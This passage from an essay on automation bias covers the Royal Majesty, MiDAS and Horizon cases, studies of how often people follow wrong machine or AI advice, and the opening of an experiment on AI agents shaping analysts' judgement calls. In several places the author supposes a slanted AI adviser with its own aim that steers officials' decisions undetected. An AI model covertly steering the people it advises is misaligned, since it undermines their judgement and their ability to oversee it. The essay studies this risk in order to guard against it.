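Nobody on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* made the easy check that was available. The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995. Within about an hour, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading without allowing for wind and current. It gave a brief alarm and then showed the letters "DR" in small type. The autopilot kept steering by the estimate.

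About 34 hours after leaving port, the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the roughly 1,500 people aboard were hurt.

The officers had plotted the position every hour, but always from the GPS receiver. They did not compare it with a separate radio navigation system that was working on the same bridge. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 1997 report, one officer saw a radar echo about where he expected a certain buoy and mistook a different buoy for it. A second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had. The board's list of probable causes included the officers' overreliance on the automated bridge, the design of the equipment and poor training.

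Ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because the navigators were trained and knew what a GPS receiver could get wrong. The equipment had worked for years, so they read the echo as confirmation. Laboratory studies of automation bias find the same habit.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraudulent benefit claims. In many cases MiDAS both flagged a claim and determined whether it was fraudulent, and no official read the file.

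MiDAS looked for mismatches between what claimants and employers had reported. It created some of these mismatches itself, because employers reported wages by the quarter and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who had worked in January and lost the job in February could then seem to have drawn wages and benefits at the same time. The system then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer checked. If the person didn't answer within ten days, it recorded fraud. The state demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

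Claimants knew they had not cheated, but each saw only their own letter. Lawyers who took on several cases could see a pattern, and a federal lawsuit followed in 2015. When agency staff eventually reviewed 22,427 findings that the system had made alone, they reversed about 93 per cent. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* that the claimants could seek damages from the state.

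MiDAS had a strong lean, because its mistakes ran almost entirely against claimants. A rule that treats silence as guilt can produce such a lean without anyone intending it. Reading the files exposed the problem, and the agency could have read a hundred of them in the first month.

### Horizon

The Post Office case lasted far longer. From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in branches across Britain. Subpostmasters, who ran most of these branches as independent businesses, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

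Faults in the Horizon software could create false shortfalls. In 2015, at Dalmellington in Scotland, a screen froze while a woman was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so the branch seemed to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu then found that the same fault had occurred 112 times since 2010.

In a sense, subpostmasters noticed such errors straight away, because they had to count the cash. But they could not show where the errors came from, because Fujitsu held the records of what Horizon had done and the lists of its known faults. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having trouble.

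Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette. Lower counts, such as Kahn and colleagues' 736, usually cover only prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, so convictions rose from an average of about eight a year to more than 50.

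Someone who had drawn that graph might have asked why so many shopkeepers with clean records had started stealing. The Post Office's explanation was that a better system was catching thefts that paper accounts had missed. The graph was consistent with both that explanation and faulty software, so someone independent had to examine the software to find out which was true.

Getting that far took a long campaign. In 2009 the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters, and a group led by one of them, Alan Bates, began to find others. Eventually 555 people sued. The court made the Post Office and Fujitsu hand over internal fault records, and experts for both sides worked through them. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled, in *Bates v Post Office*, that the original Horizon had not been remotely robust and that its bugs had caused false shortfalls. He also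 found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied.

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in *Hamilton v Post Office* in April 2021. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon and had failed to investigate or disclose them properly. Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions by an act that took effect on 24 May 2024.

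The cost of compensation is still growing. By October 2026 the government had settled 87 per cent of claims and paid out more than £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* (2026). It had also announced an investigation into software that the Post Office used before Horizon. One such program, Capture, came on floppy disks and ran on single computers. In March 2026 the first Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal. Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained about this opposition in a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). He said that when he first raised the matter, the Post Office had claimed to have no information about Capture.

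Errors can come to light and still go uncorrected. Subpostmasters knew about the shortfalls within days, Fujitsu's support staff knew about particular bugs, and a magazine reported the story in 2009. The people with formal authority continued to trust the computer's figures, or at least to say they did, for another ten years. An institution that has prosecuted hundreds of people on the basis of computer records has strong reasons not to find out that the records were wrong. I find this the most worrying case for anyone who relies on institutions to catch a slanted AI adviser.

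### The presumption that computers work

English criminal courts have also presumed since 2000 that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer's output out of court unless whoever relied on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the result. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted prosecuting bodies on dropping this test. Computer Weekly reports that it consulted the Post Office in 1995, and Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining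 access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office argued for the change. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect the following year, just as prosecutions based on Horizon began.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. This puts the initial burden on the person least able to meet it. A subpostmaster had only a till, a printout and a shortfall. Evidence of a bug was in Fujitsu's files, and it was hard to persuade a court to order their disclosure without already having some evidence of a bug.

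The presumption's effect is less certain than campaigners suggest. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted it. The old test was also not very demanding. In *R v Shephard*, a 1993 shoplifting case, the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for the computer behind the tills because she knew how it normally worked. A Post Office manager could perhaps have vouched for Horizon in much the same way. My guess is that the presumption did some harm by relieving the Post Office of any duty to check the computer, but that judges, juries and defence lawyers would mostly have believed it anyway.

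Governments have been slow to change the rule because courts use computer evidence all the time. Ministers argued in 2024 that almost every criminal case involves some, so a new burden of proof could cause great delays. Baroness Kidron, an independent member of the Lords, asked how computer evidence can be allowed to "remain above the law" if it is so common (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*).

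One solution is to treat different kinds of evidence differently. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on a reform that would cover evidence generated by software, including accounting programs, automated fraud detection and AI, but not material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The ministry also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings, which seems harder to justify on that principle, since a breathalyser calculates its result.

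Reform has made little progress since then. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back. In the debate, recorded by Parallel Parliament, she argued that a lone defendant cannot look inside a company's black box, but she then withdrew the proposal. In March she proposed a milder version, which would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

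Lord Arbuthnot, another long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. According to Parallel Parliament, he also told the Lords that the minister had written to him about other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict process for authenticating evidence. He pointed out that their courts are still functioning. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the milder version too, trusting the minister to continue.

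The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, discussed this, according to the minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026). It worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of making prosecutors prove in every case that a computer had worked. It approved a narrower draft, meant to make people comply with existing law on hearsay and computer output, and left ministers to consult the peers about it.

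The next set of changes, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), mostly took effect on 5 October. It does not appear to change the hearsay rules, so it probably did not include the draft on computer evidence. Even if ministers adopt that draft, the presumption, which Lord Arbuthnot called an absurdity, will remain.

An AI adviser's output could one day reach a criminal court under the same presumption. Baroness Kidron raised this in March, mentioning hallucinations and deepfakes. She asked how a person could contest false information without access to the system that produced it. Anyone challenging a slanted recommendation has the same difficulty.

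### How far the calculator comparison holds

People who are unworried by AI advisers sometimes compare them to calculators. Few people still do long division by hand, and very little has gone wrong as a result.

That trust is safe because a division has one right answer and can be checked quickly without relying on the calculator being tested. You can multiply the answer back, estimate it, or use another calculator. In the rule for when to check, q is close to 1 and c is a few seconds. Millions of people also do sums on machines by different makers, so a faulty model will sooner or later give an answer that differs from another machine's.

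The Pentium had both features, and its flaw still lasted more than a year. The *Royal Majesty* also had both, since a ship is in one place and a second instrument would have shown roughly where. Its error still went unnoticed for 34 hours. An easy check protects people only if somebody makes it, and people are less likely to check a device that has long been reliable.

In the Horizon case, every branch had a correct balance, but the people accused could not get the evidence they needed to establish it. Horizon seems to me a better comparison than the calculator for much of what AI advisers will do in public offices, where the supplier keeps the records, the official sees only a result, and the person affected sees only a letter.

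A plan to close schools may have neither feature. Parts of it can be checked like arithmetic. An official can add up the maintenance costs again, compare last year's forecast of pupil numbers with the actual figure, and look up a cited book. It would be reasonable to trust an AI adviser with those parts about as much as a calculator, with an occasional test. But the official has no second instrument to check how much a long bus ride should count against a leaking roof. The official can also get an accurate answer to the wrong question, as the students who squared −5.25 did.

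AI can make some checks easier. A second system could rebuild the cost comparison from the raw figures in minutes, and a program that could read thousands of fault records might have saved the subpostmasters years, if it had been given those records.

These cases offer good evidence about careless trust in faulty machines, but very little about steering by an adviser with an aim of its own. Each machine's output was eventually contradicted by a fact it could not alter, such as a burn, a sandbank, a count of votes or the cash in a drawer. An adviser that always ranks the rural school last may never be contradicted in this way. Nor did any of these machines fit its errors to the person reading them.

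The table sets out what went wrong in each case and how it came out.

| Case | What the machine got wrong | How long it went unnoticed | Who found it | By what check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered calculator | Answers too large or with the wrong sign | Many students never noticed | More often the numerate students | Their own sense of the answer, or typing it in again |
| UNIVAC, 1952 | Nothing; its operators wrongly doubted it | A few hours | Everyone, as the votes came in | The election result |
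| Therac-25 | The radiation dose, and the dose displayed | About ten months from the first known overdose | A clinic's physicist and an operator | Repeating the keystrokes at speed |
| Pentium | A small share of divisions | Over a year from its launch | Thomas Nicely, and Intel separately | The same division on other computers |
| *Royal Majesty* | The ship's position | About 34 hours | Nobody until it ran aground | The shoal |
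| MiDAS | Findings of fraud | Nearly two years before the state stopped it | Claimants and their lawyers | People reading the files |
| Horizon | The cash a branch should hold | Shortfalls seen within days; a court accepted the cause after 20 years | Subpostmasters, journalists and experts | Fault records that a court made the companies disclose |

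## How often people follow wrong advice from machines

The officers of the *Royal Majesty* and the managers of the Post Office trusted faulty machines, but we cannot tell from such cases how common the mistake is, because nobody keeps a list of the times when someone doubted a machine and was right. To measure the rate, researchers give people wrong advice and count how many follow it. Over about 30 years of studies with pilots, nurses, doctors, teachers and members of the public, they have found rates from about 7 to about 80 per cent. Much of that gap comes from differences in what they counted.

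### Pilots and students in flight simulators

In 1998 Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and two colleagues published one of the founding experiments in this field. They had 25 airline pilots fly a simulator in which the automation sometimes failed, for example by mishandling a change of altitude. The pilots could have spotted each failure on their displays, but they missed about 55 per cent of them, a kind of mistake called an omission error.

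The simulator also gave a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments stayed normal. The pilots said in a questionnaire that such a message alone would not be enough to establish a fire, yet every pilot who got the warning shut the engine down. About two thirds later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had never appeared. Shutting the engine down may have been sensible, because an airliner can fly on one engine and a real fire could kill everyone on board, but it is harder to see the false memories as caution. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (Goddard, 2012) gives the same 55 per cent for a 1997 paper by Mosier's team but lists no commission errors, so not every summary of this work includes the engine-fire result.

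A year later, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick added a comparison group. They asked 80 students to fly a simple simulator, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The students knew that the instruments were always right. Students with the computer caught only 59 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while students without it caught 97 per cent of the same events. When the instruments contradicted a recommendation, students still followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

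In both experiments the correct information was on the screen, and people only had to look.

### Where the 26 per cent figure comes from

Writers on medical AI sometimes state that wrong computer advice raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26 per cent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits this figure to a 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, but it comes from Goddard's 2012 review, which pooled four experiments. In three of them, by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, each with colleagues, clinicians read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), some of which came with a wrong computer interpretation. In the fourth, by Sowan and colleagues, nurses looked for mistakes in handwritten or computer-generated orders for children's drug infusions.

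| Experiment | Errors with the computer's output | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55 of 63 (87%) | 40 of 57 (70%) |
| Tsai, 2003 | 93 of 180 (52%) | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38 of 72 (53%) | 29 of 72 (40%) |
| Southern, 2009 | 45 of 112 (40%) | 25 of 98 (26%) |
| All four | 231 of 427 (54%) | 172 of 407 (42%) |

After weighting the experiments, Goddard put the risk ratio at 1.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.11 to 1.44. The 26 per cent increase is relative to the error rate without a computer, so it does not mean that 26 per cent of clinicians follow bad advice. Clinicians made these errors 42 per cent of the time without a computer, and wrong advice added about 12 percentage points.

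A clinician who agrees with wrong advice may already have held that opinion. Researchers can rule this out by asking for an answer before and after the advice, then counting how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. Goddard found four studies that reported this, with rates from 6 to 11 per cent of cases. The advice still did more good than harm. In one of the studies, answers changed from wrong to right in 12 per cent of cases and from right to wrong in 6 per cent. In another, correct answers rose from 29 to 50 per cent, although answers changed from right to wrong in 7 per cent of cases.

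These are mostly commission errors. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, also measured omission errors, in 120 medical students using a simulated prescribing system. Correct alerts made students much less likely to miss a prescribing error. But when the system failed to flag errors, students missed 25 to 33 per cent more of them than they did with no alerts, depending on the task. They also accepted between half and two thirds of the false alerts.

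### Weight of advice

Many important judgements are quantities, such as a forecast of pupil numbers, and people can move part of the way towards an adviser's figure. Researchers measure this movement as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an official expects a school to have 200 pupils in five years. The AI adviser forecasts 300, and the official settles on 240. The weight of advice is (240 − 200) ÷ (300 − 200), or 0.4. It would be 0 if the official ignored the advice and 1 if the official fully adopted it. The score is negative if someone moves away from the advice, and undefined if their first estimate already matched it.

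A high weight is not necessarily a mistake. If two people are equally accurate and make independent errors, the average of their estimates is better than either, so the best weight is 0.5. More generally, if neither side has a lean, the best weight for the official to use is

V(official) ÷ (V(official) + V(adviser))

where V is the average squared error. An adviser whose errors are typically half the size of the official's has a quarter of the official's V, and deserves a weight of 0.8. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically give other people's advice a weight of only about 0.3. They also cite a study of general practitioners estimating cancer risk, who gave an AI's advice a weight of about 0.54.

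The same number also measures how much of an adviser's bias carries over into the official's estimate. If an adviser's forecasts for rural schools are always 50 pupils too low, an official who gives them a weight of 0.4 will end up 20 pupils too low. That may not matter for a large school, but it could put the estimate for a small one below the size at which the municipality considers closing it.

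### Experts who judged first

Rosbach and colleagues measured both the weight of advice and how often right answers turned wrong. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the experts saw the same images with estimates from a real AI model, which was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

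The AI helped on average. Without a time limit, the experts' typical distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier figure had a weight of 0.55.

In practice, it often matters most whether a sample has at least 25 per cent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. By that standard, 38 of the 560 assisted judgements (about 7 per cent) went from right to wrong after wrong AI advice, and 29 went from wrong to right after correct advice. The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but around this threshold it caused slightly more harmful changes than helpful ones.

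Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People estimating cells by eye are not very consistent, and no group repeated the task without the AI after two weeks, so we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway.

### People with a chatbot on hand

People seem to follow wrong advice far more often in experiments where they can consult a chatbot before answering. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but many people say ten.

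In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such problems. Two thirds of the participants could ask an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer to some problems and the tempting wrong one to others. These participants asked it on slightly more than half the problems, and followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

| Condition | Correct answers |
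|---|---|
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available, giving right answers | 71.0% |
| Assistant available, giving wrong answers | 31.5% |

People with the assistant were also more confident, averaging 77 per cent compared with 65 per cent for those without it, although about half its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with very little scrutiny. The term slightly overstates the finding, because someone who thinks of ten cents, asks the assistant and gets the same answer has only had their own wrong judgement confirmed.

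Everyone in those experiments had to give an answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They ran five experiments with 3,132 people, using six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose questions that the AI model they used nearly always got wrong, though some stronger models could answer most of them.

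In one experiment with 310 people, those without AI declined to answer 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for those who could ask the AI. The result was much the same when the advice appeared automatically. Across the experiments without payment, people with AI answered correctly 9 per cent of the time, and people without it 28 per cent. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a scale of 100.

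Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know how bad it was. Someone who believes that an AI is usually right can reasonably pass on its answer, especially when there is no penalty for a mistake. The fall in correct answers is more worrying, because it means people got questions wrong that they would have got right on their own. With an AI adviser, a director might give the council a confident figure when they would otherwise have said that nobody knows which closure would save more money.

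### Harsh errors and lenient ones

People may also correct some kinds of machine error more readily than others. In an experiment with more than 1,300 Greek teachers, Rigissa Megalokonomou, Sofoklis Goulas and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos showed each teacher a wrongly graded piece of student work, telling some that a colleague had graded it and others that an AI system had. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports that teachers corrected lenient grades about equally often in both cases. When the grade was too harsh, they were significantly less likely to correct it if they thought it came from an AI, which widened the gap in grading fairness by 22 per cent. Megalokonomou attributes this to people reading strictness in a machine as competence.

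Human review could therefore steer decisions in a direction that the machine's advice did not. Suppose an AI gives 50 grades that are too harsh and 50 that are too lenient. If teachers correct 30 of the lenient grades but only 20 of the harsh ones, 30 harsh errors and 20 lenient ones remain. The teachers have halved the number of errors, but most of those left now hurt students. If officials also correct lenient errors more often than harsh ones, using an AI to assess asylum claims could lead to more wrongful refusals than wrongful acceptances, even if the AI's own errors were balanced. Nobody appears to have tested this.

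### Physicians with a language model

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025 with 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could look at recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

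The trial in Pakistan is good evidence that wrong recommendations lead to worse diagnoses than right ones, even among physicians with AI training. But both groups had ChatGPT, so part of the 14-point gap comes from the second group missing out on correct advice. The trial doesn't show how the physicians would have done with no AI. The review *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* nonetheless treats a randomised trial of this kind as a clear demonstration of automation bias.

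### Why the rates differ so much

We can see how much depends on the choice of measure by calculating several rates from a single experiment. Shaw and Nave's first experiment yields all of these:

| What to count | Result |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people followed after asking for advice | 80% |
| Fall in accuracy when the advice was wrong instead of right | 40 points |
| Rise in the risk of error, compared with having no assistant | 26% |
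| The same rise in percentage points | 14 points |
| Extra errors as a share of all questions, whether the advice was right or wrong | About 7% |

People without the assistant got 54.2 per cent of the problems wrong, and people whose assistant was wrong got 68.5 per cent wrong, a relative increase of 26 per cent. Since the assistant was wrong about half the time, the extra 14 points come to about seven more errors in every 100 questions. The tasks were very different, so the close match with Goddard's 26 per cent and the pathologists' 7 per cent is a coincidence, but it illustrates that the same behaviour can look like a minor problem or a disaster depending on how it is measured.

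The 80 per cent figure is much higher than the 14-point figure because people didn't consult the assistant on nearly half the problems, and because many who followed a wrong answer would have made the same mistake alone. The 14-point figure is more informative about steering, since it measures how often the assistant changed the outcome.

The tasks also differ in how easily people can check the advice. The students in the flight simulator could check it against an instrument, but few people can check the colour of a cartoon turtle from memory. In medicine, a second look at the evidence may not always show whether the advice is right. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Ten per cent of the cases led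 to unnecessary drug treatment.

A third difference is how often the adviser is wrong. Researchers need plenty of wrong advice to study, so their advisers often fail on a third or half of the questions. This leads to more harmful decisions than a good adviser would cause. But people who see many errors may grow suspicious, so the experiments could underestimate how readily people follow the rare mistakes of an adviser that is nearly always right. Goddard's review supports this concern, because several studies found that people became more complacent with systems that were highly but not perfectly reliable.

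### When people reject the machine

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion". In their experiments, people chose whether their bonus should depend on the forecasts of a statistical model or of a human, for example about how well business school applicants would do. In the first experiment, roughly two thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. The model was more accurate than the humans, but people were less willing to forgive its mistakes.

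Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite in 2019. People relied more on the same advice when they were told it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, which the researchers called algorithm appreciation. When participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates an average of 45% of the way toward the advice if they were told it came from an algorithm, and 30% if they were told it came from people.

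The two results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People may start with a favourable view of machines and lose it once they see errors. But how much they lose varies a lot. The students who noticed that a calculator was giving wrong answers went on using it about as often as everyone else.

Generative AI seems to cause a fairly mild form of this aversion. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and got one, three or five out of ten wrong. Participants then bid for a chance to use the tool, which would earn them 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If the tool kept failing at the same rate, using it would be worth an average of 45 cents after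 one error and 25 after five. People therefore undervalued the tool when it made few errors, and their bids fell by only 6 cents when its expected value fell by 20. They may also have doubted their own ability to write the instructions, which would lower all the bids.

Aversion offers some protection against an adviser that makes obvious mistakes, but less against one whose bias never produces a visible mistake. Experiments with advisers that have a hidden bias test this more directly.

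The best evidence about officials comes from three experiments in the Netherlands by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants had to make a decision about a teacher's job, using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert that conflicted with other information they had. They did not follow the algorithm more than the human expert in any of the experiments, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no general automation bias.

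In the second experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, equally so for machine and human advice. The civil servants did not do this. They took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made them more careful.

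These results are reassuring only in that the civil servants trusted algorithms no more than human experts. They could still have followed wrong advice from both equally often. The Greek teachers treated the two sources differently, but only when the grade was harsh. Researchers who compared the sources on lenient grades alone would have found no automation bias either.

### What makes people check

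Expertise in the task helps people avoid following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
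|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, radiologists with different levels of experience did almost equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not see how much experience helped. When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong. The pathologists showed a similar pattern, with reliance on the AI about 0.18 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, among those with over 15 years' experience than among those with under five.

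But experts can also ignore good advice. Logg and colleagues found that national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. Knowing about AI also doesn't have the same effect as knowing the task. Monash Business School reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade.

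People follow wrong advice clearly less often when they are paid for correct answers and given feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback, but still followed more than half of it. The feedback probably accounts for some of the difference, because it let people discover that the assistant was unreliable. Officials who plan schools or decide asylum claims rarely learn so quickly whether they were right, if they ever do.

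Marcoccia and colleagues tested payment without that kind of feedback. Participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to AI advice, correct answers rose by five to seven percentage points in each of three experiments. They declined slightly more often, but at most 8 per cent of the time, compared with 21 to 41 per cent for people with the same payments but no AI. The sums were tiny, so we can't conclude that larger ones would fail.

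Employers can also hold people responsible for their decisions, but *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* reports mixed results. Two studies found that making people accountable reduced automation bias, while a third found that only people who already felt accountable made fewer errors. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes flight simulations in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people flying alone. A second signature on a school plan may therefore be less of a safeguard than it seems. In the same research, people did better when experimenters told them about automation bias and encouraged them to check what the system told them.

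The evidence that more time would help is weaker than one might expect. The pathologists made half of their judgements under a ten-second countdown, and they changed right answers to wrong ones 19 times out of 280 both with and without it. The errors were larger under time pressure, though, averaging 28 points from the truth instead of 19, and reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Shaw and Nave gave some people only 30 seconds per problem. These people were less accurate, but they followed wrong advice 72 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people with unlimited time. A countdown is very different from a week with too many cases, and more time helps only people who have some way to check the advice. For example, more days to read the Tromsø plan would have helped a director who used them to look up the sources.

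*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether an AI adviser can help people check its answers by explaining its reasoning. The study used science and mathematics problems too hard for the participants to solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. The shares of wrong answers accepted can be calculated from the precision and recall figures in the paper.

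| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only seeing arguments both for and against the answer led people to accept more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones. With just 25 people in each group, a gap between 53 and 47 per cent could easily be chance. The result is still plausible, because a one-sided explanation gives the reader no reason to doubt the answer. But the benefit of showing both sides depends on the AI arguing honestly against its own answer.

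Explanations seem to work better when they make an AI's answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported experiments in which people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer much easier to verify, for example by marking where a path hit a wall. They did little when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze. In the rule for when to check, a good explanation lowers c, the effort of checking. For a school plan, linking each figure to its row in the budget would probably help more than a page of reasoning.

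People can also decide before they see the advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested this in 2022 with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague when they disagreed with it. In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos compared several designs that make people think before accepting AI advice, including deciding first. The designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less, and the designs mainly helped those who enjoy effortful thinking.

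So deciding first makes people more independent without necessarily making them better at telling good advice from bad. The pathologists had all judged the images alone two weeks earlier, and they still gave the AI's advice nearly as much weight as their own judgment. For an institution, the larger benefit of deciding first may be the written record. If the officials in Tromsø had listed the schools they would close before they opened ChatGPT, anyone could have compared that list with the final plan to see what had changed.

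## Do people notice when an AI adviser leans one way?

The officials in Tromsø did not write such a list, and few officials would. Researchers can also measure steering by randomly choosing which way an adviser leans and checking whether people's decisions follow. This works even if neither option is a mistake. The researchers can then ask people whether they noticed anything.

Anthropic published an experiment of this kind in October 2026. Its *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that when experts work with an AI agent, the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether experts actually make those decisions.

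### Fifty analysts and a coin

The 50 participants were professional analysts who knew causal inference, the methods for estimating what a programme has caused. They received data about a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advice service, and had to recommend whether to expand or end the service. The cooperative's board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 per cent. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data analysis.

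The board had not defined productivity or said how to compare farms, so analysts had to make four choices before they could recommend anything. Turner (2026) reproduces the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield relative to operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare farms' levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how farms changed over time |
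| Farms to cover | Those that enrolled | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Bigger producers count more |
| Recommendation | Expand the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For example, yield per hectare shows whether the land produces more, but a farm can raise it by spending heavily on fertiliser, and a measure based on costs would include that spending.

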